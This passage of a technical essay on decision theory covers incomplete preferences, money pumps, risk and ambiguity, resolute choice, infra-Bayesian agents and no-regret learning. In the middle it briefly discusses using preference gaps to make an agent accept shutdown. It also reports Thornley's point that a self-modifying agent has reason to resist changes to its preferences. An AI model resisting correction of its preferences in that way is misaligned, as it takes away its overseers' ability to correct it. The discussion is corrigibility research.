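Only the plan never to swap is unacceptable, since always swapping beats it at every weight. But refusing to swap after heads is part of one acceptable plan, and refusing after tails is part of another. If the woman waits for the coin to land and then does whatever she likes, she may be disposed to refuse in both cases, which amounts to the unacceptable plan. She needs to settle what she would do in each case and stick to it, even though only one case will occur. Petersen's guarantee for chance events applies to whole plans, so it doesn't cover an agent that decides each branch separately and forgets the other.

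### Acting as if the preferences were complete

Wentworth and Lorell's subagents would have agreed on the plan to swap in both cases. A maximiser that gave sentiment a weight between 0.5 and about 0.524 would also choose that plan. With a lower weight it would swap only on tails, and with a higher weight only on heads. So whichever acceptable plan the woman adopts, she behaves in this tree exactly like an agent with complete preferences.

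Wentworth objected that, as he understood the rule in Petersen's work, the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For an application such as getting an agent to accept shutdown, he cared about what the agent would actually do, not whether other plans had also been acceptable.

Petersen replies that no single utility function predicts what the agent will do across different problems. If we offer the woman the watch, the watch with $1,000, or the album, she will take either of the last two. We could represent this by assuming that she is indifferent between those two. But if we then offered her the watch with $1,000, the album, or the album with $1,000, she would have to take the album with $1,000 under this assumption. In fact, she might take the watch with $1,000. We can fit a utility function to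 any one of her choices after the fact, but we would need different functions on different occasions.

This reply works for separate problems but is less convincing when one agent foresees a long series of choices whose results add up. In one of Petersen's examples, an agent chooses twice and keeps both results. Suppose the woman first chooses between the watch alone and the album plus $1,000, and then between the watch plus $1,000 and the album alone. Ending up with just the watch and the album is unacceptable, because she could have had both items and $2,000. So if she takes the watch first, she must take the watch plus $1,000 second, even though she would have been free to take the album if that had been her only choice.

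The more choices of this kind she foresees, the less freedom she has in how she makes them. If she gives up a lot of money for a little sentimental value in one choice and refuses a better rate in another, she could have more of both by doing the reverse. Over a long series, her results must come close to those she would get by applying one exchange rate throughout. Her preferences don't determine that rate, but she would look very much like a utility maximiser to an observer of the whole series. Petersen's theorems guarantee that she avoids sure loss in such a series. They don't show that her gaps will affect her behaviour much once she has chosen a plan.

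Even a single sequence of offers can make an agent act as if it had a preference. When the dealer first offers the album and then the watch with $1,000, Dynamic Strong Maximality requires the woman to accept the first swap, because she can reach both acceptable outcomes only by accepting it. She therefore gives up the watch every time, though she has no preference between it and the album. This matters for proposals that use gaps to make an agent accept shutdown, because a gap between two outcomes does not by itself stop an agent from acting to move from one to the other.

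### How far completion can go

Petersen uses the word "trammelling" for a narrower effect, in which repeated choices shrink the set of options acceptable to the agent. He argues that this never happens if the agent knows its decision tree, or has probabilities for how the tree might continue. He compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument and not a theorem.

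He does prove theorems about agents that are unaware of some possibilities. If the tree turns out to be larger than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely among the initially acceptable options. New outcomes can restrict that choice. Suppose the woman takes the album, believing that her only other option is the watch. A dealer then unexpectedly offers to trade her the watch for the album and $1,000. If she applies the rule to the whole enlarged tree, she must refuse, because she could have had the watch without paying the $1,000. She therefore reliably keeps the album, even though she doesn't consider the watch less $1,000 to be worse.

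Petersen limits this effect by sorting outcomes into comparability classes. The agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. He proves that the agent always remains free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. These are the best outcomes in each class, so the agent can't have turned down anything it prefers to them.

The bound is weaker than it may look, because the agent may rarely be offered the best outcome in a class. If the woman once gave up an excellent watch for the album, she must then refuse to trade the album for any lesser watch, and she may be offered only lesser watches. Full completion never occurs, but she may never face the choices that remain open to her.

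The bound also assumes that comparability is transitive, and the woman's preferences violate this assumption. She can compare the watch plus $6,000 with both the watch alone and the album, but she can't compare the watch alone with the album. Transitivity fails in the same way whenever a large enough improvement to one of two incomparable options would make them comparable. The theorem therefore applies to agents for which no amount of one kind of good makes up for another, such as an agent that can't compare outcomes of different kinds however good or bad they are. It doesn't apply to a person with a vague exchange rate. Petersen also doesn't prove a bound for agents that are unaware of part of a tree with chance events, although he suspects that such trees would not change his main conclusions.

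Whoever designs or trains an agent could also complete its preferences, since they can see losses that the agent can't. Thornley reads Wentworth and Lorell's argument this way, with a far-sighted designer setting the preferences of a short-sighted agent. He shows that even then, complete preferences don't always help. Suppose an agent that looks only one step ahead must choose between the watch and the album. In half of its situations, taking the album would lead to an offer of the watch and $1,000, and in the other half, taking the watch would lead to an offer of the album and $1,000. If the agent takes the watch with probability p, it misses a better version of what it has with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p, so making it always choose the album wouldn't help.

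If 60% of situations reward taking the album first, always choosing the album reduces the chance of a missed gain to 40%. Giving the agent foresight and the Caprice Rule would reduce that chance to zero without filling the gaps in its preferences. But if foresight is hard to instil, training might fill those gaps instead, and no theorem about the agent's rule excludes that.

An agent that can modify itself may not preserve its preference gaps either. If it prefers the watch to the album, it has a reason to resist any change that would reverse this preference, because it would then choose the option it now ranks lower. Thornley admits that a gap gives no such reason. If the woman, who has no preference between the two, came to prefer the album, she would choose it over the watch, and she has no objection to that now. He calls this a serious limitation and suggests training agents to value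 their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that training.

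## Rules that treat risk and ambiguity differently

An agent can rank every pair of options and still have no utility function if its preferences violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example, which uses four lotteries.

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
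| Third | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Fourth | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer the first lottery to the second and the fourth to the third. The 89% column is the same within each pair, so the first two lotteries differ in exactly the way the last two do. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the first to the second to prefer the third to the fourth. If $0 has utility 0 and $1 million has utility 1, preferring the first to the second implies that $5 million has utility below 1.1, while preferring the fourth to the third implies that its utility is above 1.1.

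### Giving less weight to unlikely benefits

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017), Lara Buchak defends a rule that permits these choices. In her example, a man can take a dull but stable job, worth 4 to him, or join a start-up.

| Result of the start-up | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | 0.2 | 1 |
| Moderate success | 0.5 | 4 |
| Great success | 0.29 | 6 |
| Amazing success | 0.01 | 7 |

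The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, so a maximiser would join it. We can reach the same figure by adding up benefits. He is certain of at least 1, and he has a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 0.01 chance of a final 1:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, replaces each probability p in this sum with r(p). The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 and represents how much the agent cares about benefits that it may not get. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

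1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10,

and he takes the stable job. If r(p) is the square root of p, the start-up is worth 4.88. In general, for utilities u₁ to uₙ in ascending order, the value of a gamble is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

The rule can accommodate the common choices between Allais's lotteries. Let r(p) = p² and let $5 million have utility 2. The first lottery is then worth 1 and the second 0.9901, while the third is worth 0.0121 and the fourth 0.02, so the agent prefers the first to the second and the fourth to the third. The agent assigns utilities to outcomes, but no assignment would make these choices maximise probability-weighted average utility.

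Buchak proves a representation theorem for risk-weighted expected utility from axioms strictly weaker than those for expected utility. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that a strictly increasing risk function ensures that the agent respects stochastic dominance in single choices. If one gamble gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level, the agent prefers it.

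### Paying to avoid an offer

Violating independence can cause problems when an agent makes more than one choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump that works on agents who violate independence, even if they have foresight. We can build such a pump from Allais's lotteries.

Suppose a contestant with the risk function p² has won $1 million. There is an 11% chance that the host will offer to exchange it for a ticket with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the host makes the offer, she will value the ticket at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, and accept. But before she knows whether the offer will come, planning to accept it is equivalent to holding Allais's second lottery, which she values at 0.9901, less than the 1 she assigns to keeping the million.

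A sophisticated contestant will pay a small fee now to rule out the offer, which leaves her with $1 million less the fee, whatever happens. This is a sure loss, because she could have had the full million by paying nothing and declining the offer. A naive contestant would plan to decline and then accept. She would end up with a lottery she had ranked below the million, but not a sure loss, since she might win $5 million. A resolute contestant would decline as planned and keep the million.

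Buchak argues that no argument for expected utility as the only rational rule succeeds, including the argument that agents who follow her rule accept sure losses or forgo sure gains. Even if she is right about rationality, her rule combined with sophisticated choice doesn't give a designer a guarantee against sure loss.

### Ellsberg's urn

Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and ambiguity when they are unknown. The standard example of ambiguity, from Daniel Ellsberg, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that a ball drawn from the urn will be red than that it will be black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, since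 a yellow ball would win either of the last two bets.

Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, does fit them. The agent uses a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. It finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the option for which this value is highest. For the urn, the set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. Suppose each bet pays 1 unit of utility if it wins and 0 if it loses.

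| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The maxmin agent chooses red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second, which violates the counterpart of independence for unknown probabilities. It values a bet on black alone at 0, and a bet on yellow alone at 0. But if a fair coin decides which of the two colours it bets on, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so it prefers the mixture to either bet.

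An agent with a credal set can give up a different axiom. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare two such rules. Under Truman Bewley's rule, one option is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The agent can't rank red against black, so its preferences are incomplete, though they are transitive and satisfy independence. Under the other rule, it is enough for the expected utility to be at least as high under one distribution. This agent finds red and black equally good, and still would if red paid slightly more, so its preferences are complete but not transitive. Petersen's theorems with chance events don't cover Bewley's rule, because they assume a single probability function.

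People's choices vary. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three assets with the same structure of known and unknown odds as Ellsberg's urn. A model that includes maxmin as a special case explained the choices of 42.9% of participants better than the assumption that they treated the three possibilities as equally likely. That assumption was the better explanation for 44.8%.

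### Switching and switching back

Suppose a maxmin gambler holds the bet on "red or yellow". A dealer offers to exchange it for the bet on "black or yellow" for a fee of 0.05. After the draw, the dealer will announce whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, offer to reverse the exchange for another 0.05.

```
She holds "red or yellow"
 |
 |-- keep it
 |
 '-- pay 0.05 for "black or yellow"
       |
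       |-- "yellow" -------> she wins
       |
       '-- "not yellow"
             |
             |-- hold "black or yellow"
             |
             '-- pay 0.05 for "red or yellow"
```

The table shows what each plan pays for each colour, after fees, and its lowest expected value at the outset.

| Plan | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "red or yellow" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
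| Switch and hold | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.617 |
| Switch, then switch back | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.95 | 0.233 |

A naive gambler switches bets, intending to keep the new one. If she hears "not yellow", she conditionalises every distribution in her credal set. The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of black from 0 to 2/3. Her new bet can now win only on black, so its lowest expected value is 0 before fees, compared with 1/3 for the old bet. She therefore pays 0.05 to switch back. Whatever the colour of the ball, she ends up with less than if she had kept her first bet.

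A sophisticated gambler foresees this, so she compares the last plan in the table with the first and keeps "red or yellow". She avoids the naive gambler's loss, but because of the announcement she gives up a bet that she values at 0.617. If the dealer will keep quiet for a fee of 0.10, she pays it, switches and holds, for an expected value of 0.517. She would also pay to bind herself to hold. Either way, whichever colour is drawn, she ends up with less than if she had listened for free and held anyway. Free information therefore hurts her, though it can't hurt a maximiser that conditionalises.

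The resolute gambler switches and holds, so her expected value is 0.617 whatever the proportion of black balls. But she must keep a bet on black after hearing "not yellow", even though paying to get a bet on red then looks better under her updated distributions.

The sophisticated agent's difficulty arises even when the agent learns nothing about the ball. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998) adds a fair coin to Ellsberg's urn. The agent can take a fixed bet now, or wait for the toss and then choose a bet, for a prize of, say, 100.

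| Option | What it pays |
|---|---|
| Wait, coin lands heads | 100 on red, or 100 on black plus a sure 2 |
| Wait, coin lands tails | 100 on red, or 100 on yellow plus a sure 2 |
| Take the fixed bet | 100 if heads and black, or tails and yellow, plus a sure 1 |

If the agent waits, it will bet on red whether the coin lands heads or tails, with an expected payoff of 33.3. The fixed bet wins with a known probability of 1/3 and is worth 34.3, so the sophisticated agent takes it. But waiting, then betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, would pay exactly 1 more than the fixed bet in every case. Jaffray's agent follows a related rule, Choquet expected utility, which replaces r(p) in Buchak's formula with a weight for each event. A maxmin agent would make the same choices here.

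### Keeping to a plan one no longer prefers

Resolute choice protects both kinds of agent from sure loss in any finite tree. If one plan yields more than another in every state, it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the credal set. Its lowest expected value is therefore also higher, so a maxmin agent won't adopt the other plan. An agent that follows Buchak's rule won't either, because that rule respects stochastic dominance. An agent of either kind that carries out the plan it ranked best at the outset cannot end up with a sure loss. On this reasoning, avoiding sure loss requires neither independence nor a utility function.

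Resolute choice gives up separability, the principle that a choice in one part of a decision tree should depend only on what the agent can still reach. Jaffray recounts that Mark Machina accepted this in 1989. In Jaffray's example, the resolute agent bets on black after heads because it would have bet on yellow after tails, and the two bets together remove the ambiguity. If the fixed bet were worthless and the tails branch offered black instead of yellow, the best plan would be to bet on red both times, so the agent would choose red after heads even though its options there were the same.

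Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice in 1990, saw it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. A sophisticated chooser instead treats her later selves as players in a game who will each do what suits them, and she ends up with one outcome even though another would have been better for all of them. Jaffray argues that a later self should cooperate because successive selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

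In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan even when it would prefer not to. He considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. The plan was worth adopting because it was better than no plan, but once the gambler hears "not yellow", the alternative to holding black is red, which she prefers.

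In two other versions, the agent either changes its preferences when it adopts a plan or loses the ability to deviate from the plan. Gustafsson replies that both versions add an option that wasn't in the original tree. If we include that option in the tree, we can also attach a penalty large enough to make it unattractive. If an agent has to replace its preferences to escape a money pump, that suggests something was wrong with them.

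The agent might instead value steadfastness for its own sake, either as a separate second-order preference or as part of each outcome. Gustafsson thinks the agent's overall preferences should already include any second-order preference. He also argues that caring about an abandoned alternative means caring about a sunk cost. In the last version, the agent keeps to a plan only when it doesn't prefer to deviate. This mild resoluteness protected the woman with the watch, but it can't help the gambler, who strictly prefers red. Gustafsson doubts that even the woman would have a reason to keep to her plan.

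These are strong objections to resolute choice as an account of rational agency, but they count for less against a machine. A programmer can write software that selects a complete policy before it starts and then executes it, and the proof above applies to that software whether or not it has a reason to continue at each step. Gustafsson could fairly say that such a program faces a different decision tree, since it can't deviate. The designer therefore has to ensure that it can't. If the program can re-plan halfway through with its updated distributions, it behaves like the naive gambler and the guarantee no longer holds.

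### Computing a plan worth keeping

A resolute agent first has to find a good plan. Without separability, it can't find the best plan by backward induction, and comparing all the plans directly may be intractable even in a medium-sized decision tree. Jaffray proposes procedures that avoid both problems.

The agent first picks several probability distributions that give every state a positive probability. For each, it uses ordinary backward induction to find the plan with the highest expected gain. None of these plans is dominated, since a plan that did at least as well in every state and better in some would have a higher expected gain. Together, the plans form a smaller tree.

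In the procedure that Jaffray calls justifiable choice, the agent then makes sophisticated choices within the smaller tree, using its real preferences. It will never be exploited by a money pump or pay to avoid information, because no undominated plan includes such a payment. But it may combine the first half of one undominated plan with the second half of another, and Jaffray gives an example in which the combination is dominated.

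A stricter procedure prevents this. As the agent works back from the end of the tree, it uses its real preferences to choose only among complete continuations that belong to one of the original plans. The result is always undominated, but a later self may have to accept a continuation that it likes much less than another. Jaffray therefore considers limiting how much each self will sacrifice. With that limit, the procedure can fail because every candidate may be unacceptable to some later self.

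The strict procedure always ends with a plan that maximises expected gain for some probability distribution. Someone who observed the agent in only one decision tree could therefore mistake it for an ordinary maximiser of expected gain. They could tell the difference only by comparing its choices across trees, as when it bets on black after heads in one tree and on red after heads in the other.

### A floor on expected value

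If a maxmin agent's best plan has a lowest expected value of v across its credal set, the agent is guaranteed an expected value of at least v whichever distribution in the set is correct. An agent that maximises expected utility for one distribution has no such guarantee if another distribution is correct.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. A maxmin agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it an average payout of at least 0.4. An agent confident that the first machine is better may average only 0.3. An expected-utility maximiser that considers all the permitted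 probabilities equally likely would also choose the second machine, so the maxmin agent's advantage is over an agent whose prior happens to favour the first.

The maxmin agent can give up higher payoffs to keep its floor. It will stay with the second machine even if the first has paid out more for a thousand rounds, because an adversary could be waiting for it to switch. The floor also holds only if the true distribution is in the credal set. Widening the set makes this more likely but can lower the floor until it is worthless, as it is for the bet on black.

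### Updating without forgetting the other branches

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the worst-case floor but changes how the agent updates. It grew out of a problem with the usual learning guarantees for Bayesian agents, which assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. This is implausible if the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy comes from a certain class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, so if Alice learns well, Bob's assumption may be false. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis need not describe the whole environment, and the agent assumes the worst case for whatever it leaves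 out.

When an ordinary maxmin agent conditionalises, it discards the value it would have received in the branches its observation ruled out. As Aryal and colleagues explain, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps that value. It stores each distribution together with a constant. After an observation, it restricts the distribution to the outcomes still possible and adds the expected value of the excluded outcomes to the constant.

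We can apply this to the gambler who has switched to "black or yellow" and heard "not yellow". Let b be the probability of black under one of her distributions. The yellow branch would have paid 0.95 with probability 2/3 − b, so she adds 0.95(2/3 − b) to the value of each option.

- Holding is worth −0.05 × 1/3 + 0.95b + 0.95(2/3 − b), which is 0.617 for every b.
- Switching back is worth 0.90 × 1/3 − 0.10b + 0.95(2/3 − b), which falls to 0.233 when b is 2/3.

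The two plans had these same values at the outset, so she holds. The agent then rescales all its values, which doesn't change their order. This method gives every continuation the score of the plan it belongs to, and the best plan remains best as the agent learns more.

If the credal set contains a single distribution, the constant is the same for every option, so the result is ordinary conditionalising. With several distributions, the constant depends on which one is correct, and this is how the excluded branch affects the choice. The gambler no longer acts against her preferences, since her updated preferences favour holding. But they favour it because of a yellow ball that she knows nobody drew, which violates the separability principle that Gustafsson defends. The agent also needs to know what it would have received in the excluded branches, so it can't judge its options by their future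 results alone.

### What Kosoy and her co-authors have proved

The main theorems concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees the result each time. In the robust version, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. In every round, an adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm. The learner's regret is how far its total reward over all the rounds falls short of the total expected reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis.

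Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) showed that, for a large class of these problems, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) gave a bound for the linear case that matches the one for ordinary linear bandits. Neither result guarantees that the learner can run in a reasonable time.

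Kosoy and Pathak give such a learner for a special case. Arms are points in one ball and results are points in another, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average result must satisfy. The solution set of these equations must also not be nearly tangent to the ball of possible results. Under these assumptions, the learner runs in polynomial time and its regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on √T in the worst case.

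A simpler version of their algorithm, with regret that grows as T^(2/3), shows how to learn a floor. The learner keeps a region of average results that it considers possible. It chooses the arm with the best worst case within that region, plays it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the region if the average result falls outside it. Because the region starts small, the learner overestimates the floors at first and tries arms that may do worse than expected. It doesn't need to learn about results that the adversary could produce but never does.

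Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so these are unlikely to have an efficient learner. These theorems don't cover an agent whose early choices change what it can do later, because a bandit problem starts afresh each round.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on two arms, one of which gave rewards more often. In risky worlds, that arm also had some chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

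| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in the risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, without needing that prior. It did far better than a Bayesian whose prior was almost exactly backwards, though that is an extreme comparison. When nearly every world was safe, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The implementation handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state, so it can't yet be used to test whether the update rule makes an agent stick to a plan of several steps.

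## Learning with low regret and resisting limited exploiters

The maxmin agent's guarantee depends on its credal set, but some learning algorithms have guarantees that assume no probabilities. These guarantees limit the agent's regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best strategy in a fixed class.

Suppose a delivery company's program picks one of ten routes for each of 10,000 deliveries. After each delivery, it learns how slow every route was that day, measured as a loss from 0 to 1. An obvious rule is to take the route with the lowest total loss so far. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that this rule can fail completely, as can every rule without randomness. With two routes, an adversary who knows the rule can block whichever route the program is about to take and keep the other clear. After 10,000 deliveries, the program has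 a total loss of 10,000, but at least one of the routes has a total loss of no more than 5,000.

### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative-weights algorithm, also called exponential weights or Hedge, avoids this by choosing at random.

1. Give each of the N strategies a weight of 1.
2. Choose a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate.
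4. Return to the second step.

The table follows three routes with a learning rate of about 0.69, which halves a route's weight whenever its loss is 1.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances in round 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Losses in round 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Chances in round 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| Losses in round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Chances in round 3 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | |

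The proof that regret stays low tracks the total weight, which starts at N. In each round its logarithm falls by at least η times the program's expected loss, less η²/8. After T rounds the total is still at least the weight of the best route, which is e^(−η × that route's total loss). Putting the two facts together gives

expected regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A high learning rate makes the first term small, because the program settles on good routes sooner, but it makes the second term large, because the program overreacts to misleading runs. Setting η to √(8 ln N/T) balances the two and keeps expected regret to at most √((T ln N)/2). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) takes this bound from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. For ten routes and 10,000 deliveries, the learning rate is 0.043 and the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per delivery.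 With a million routes, the bound would be only 263. The bound holds for any sequence of traffic conditions fixed in advance.

According to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a careful analysis of the algorithm gives a bound that matches the known lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A company that doesn't know how many deliveries it will make can lower the learning rate as it goes. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, or about 152 here.

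Low regret also limits sure loss. Suppose one of an agent's ten strategies is to refuse every bet, and it can win or lose at most 50 cents on each bet. Over 10,000 bets, it will on average end up at most $107 worse off than if it had refused them all, so a bookmaker may still profit, but by no more than about a cent per bet.

However, low regret ensures good performance only if the class of rivals includes a good one. If all ten routes are bad, the program can have low regret and still perform badly.

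### Keeping several averages within bounds

Multiplicative weights assigns no probabilities to the losses, but it needs a single number for each result. In 1956 the statistician David Blackwell proved a theorem about results that consist of several numbers.

Suppose an ambulance service stations its one vehicle in the north or the south of a county each day. One emergency call comes in per day, and the service misses it if the ambulance is on the wrong side. The service wants to miss northern calls on at most 25% of days and southern calls on at most 25% of days, whatever the pattern of calls. No fixed routine can guarantee this, because the ambulance would have to be in the north at least 75% of the time in case every call came from there, and in the south at least 75% of the time for the same reason.

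Blackwell's strategy works because it responds to the record. Suppose that after 100 days the service has missed 35 northern and 30 southern calls. These exceed the targets by 10 and 5, so the next day the service stations the ambulance in the north with probability 10/15. If only one side exceeds its target, the ambulance goes there. The expected distance between the record and the target shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/√T.

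Blackwell called a target set approachable if some strategy brings the average result arbitrarily close to it against any opponent. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) states his theorem that a closed, convex set is approachable if and only if every half-space containing it is approachable. When the result is a pair of numbers, a half-space is everything on one side of a straight line. For the ambulance, each relevant line puts a weight of a on the northern miss rate and 1 − a on the southern one, and the weighted total must not exceed 25%. Stationing the ambulance in the north with probability a meets this limit, because the expected weighted miss rate is a(1 − a) whichever side the call comes from, and a(1 − a) is never more than 1/4.

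A target of 20% for each side fails the test. If a coin toss decides where each call comes from, the service misses half of all calls on average, so the two miss rates can't both stay below 20%.

The service never has to decide how many missed southern calls are as bad as one missed northern call. Its strategy uses weights, but they change with the record, so no single exchange rate explains its choices.

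Low regret is a special case of approachability. We can list how much better each fixed route would have done on average, and make the target a list with no positive entries. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) proves the converse, that a low-regret algorithm can solve any approachability problem. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) examines whether converting between the two problems preserves the speed of convergence. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) extends the equivalence to gradient equilibrium, which requires the average gradient of the losses at the agent's choices to approach zero. These results let a designer reuse an algorithm built for one kind of guarantee to get another.

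### An opponent who plans ahead

A strategic opponent, unlike traffic, can respond to the program's past choices. In the game below, a learner chooses A, B or C while an opponent chooses X or Y. Each cell gives the learner's payoff and then the opponent's.

| | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays X | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Opponent plays Y | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

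Suppose the opponent plays X for 5,000 rounds and Y for the next 5,000. A learner that uses multiplicative weights soon settles on A and builds up a total of about 500. When the opponent switches to Y, A loses 1 per round but still has the highest total for about 500 rounds. The learner then moves to C, whose total is 0. B would now be the better choice, but its total is −4,500 and doesn't return to 0 until the last round. The opponent earns 2 per round while the learner plays C, or about 9,000 in all.

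The learner has almost no regret. It ends with a total of about 0, and it would have received −4,500 by always playing A, or 0 by always playing B or always playing C. But it would have gained about 4,500 by playing B instead each time it played C.

The usual benchmark for the opponent is its Stackelberg value, the most it could average by announcing a fixed mixture of X and Y and letting the learner choose its best reply. In this game the value is 0, because the opponent profits from C only if it plays Y more than half the time, and the learner would then choose B. The opponent, however, averages 0.9 by exploiting the learner's slowness.

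Mark Braverman and colleagues studied this problem for a seller and a learning buyer in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017). Hartline recounts that some low-regret learners let an opponent earn more than its Stackelberg value. But low regret doesn't make such exploitation inevitable. Braverman and colleagues also constructed a low-regret algorithm for the buyer that keeps the seller's revenue close to what the best one-off auction would earn.

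Low swap regret is a stronger condition. Swap regret compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action with another, such as playing B whenever it played C. In the example, swap regret is about 4,500. Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret can't average more than its Stackelberg value plus an amount that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. If the learner has only two actions, ordinary low regret is enough. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is also necessary. For any learner without it, there is a game in which an opponent can beat its Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

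Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to convert any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy learns what to play in place of its own action. The swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' regrets. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, ten bounds of about 107.3 add up to about 1,073, or 0.107 per round, so the swap-regret guarantee takes more rounds to become useful than the guarantee for a single copy.

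This protection is also limited. An opponent facing a single low-regret learner can always secure at least its Stackelberg value, although *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that this can fail when there are two learners. If the opponent's Stackelberg value leaves the learner with very little, low swap regret doesn't change that.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

No real reasoner can be safe from every bookmaker who knows more logic than it does. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires protection only against exploiters whose computing time is also limited.

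Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the reasoner's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

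Each day, we value a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved by that day. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that the trader risks a bounded amount and can make an unbounded profit. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

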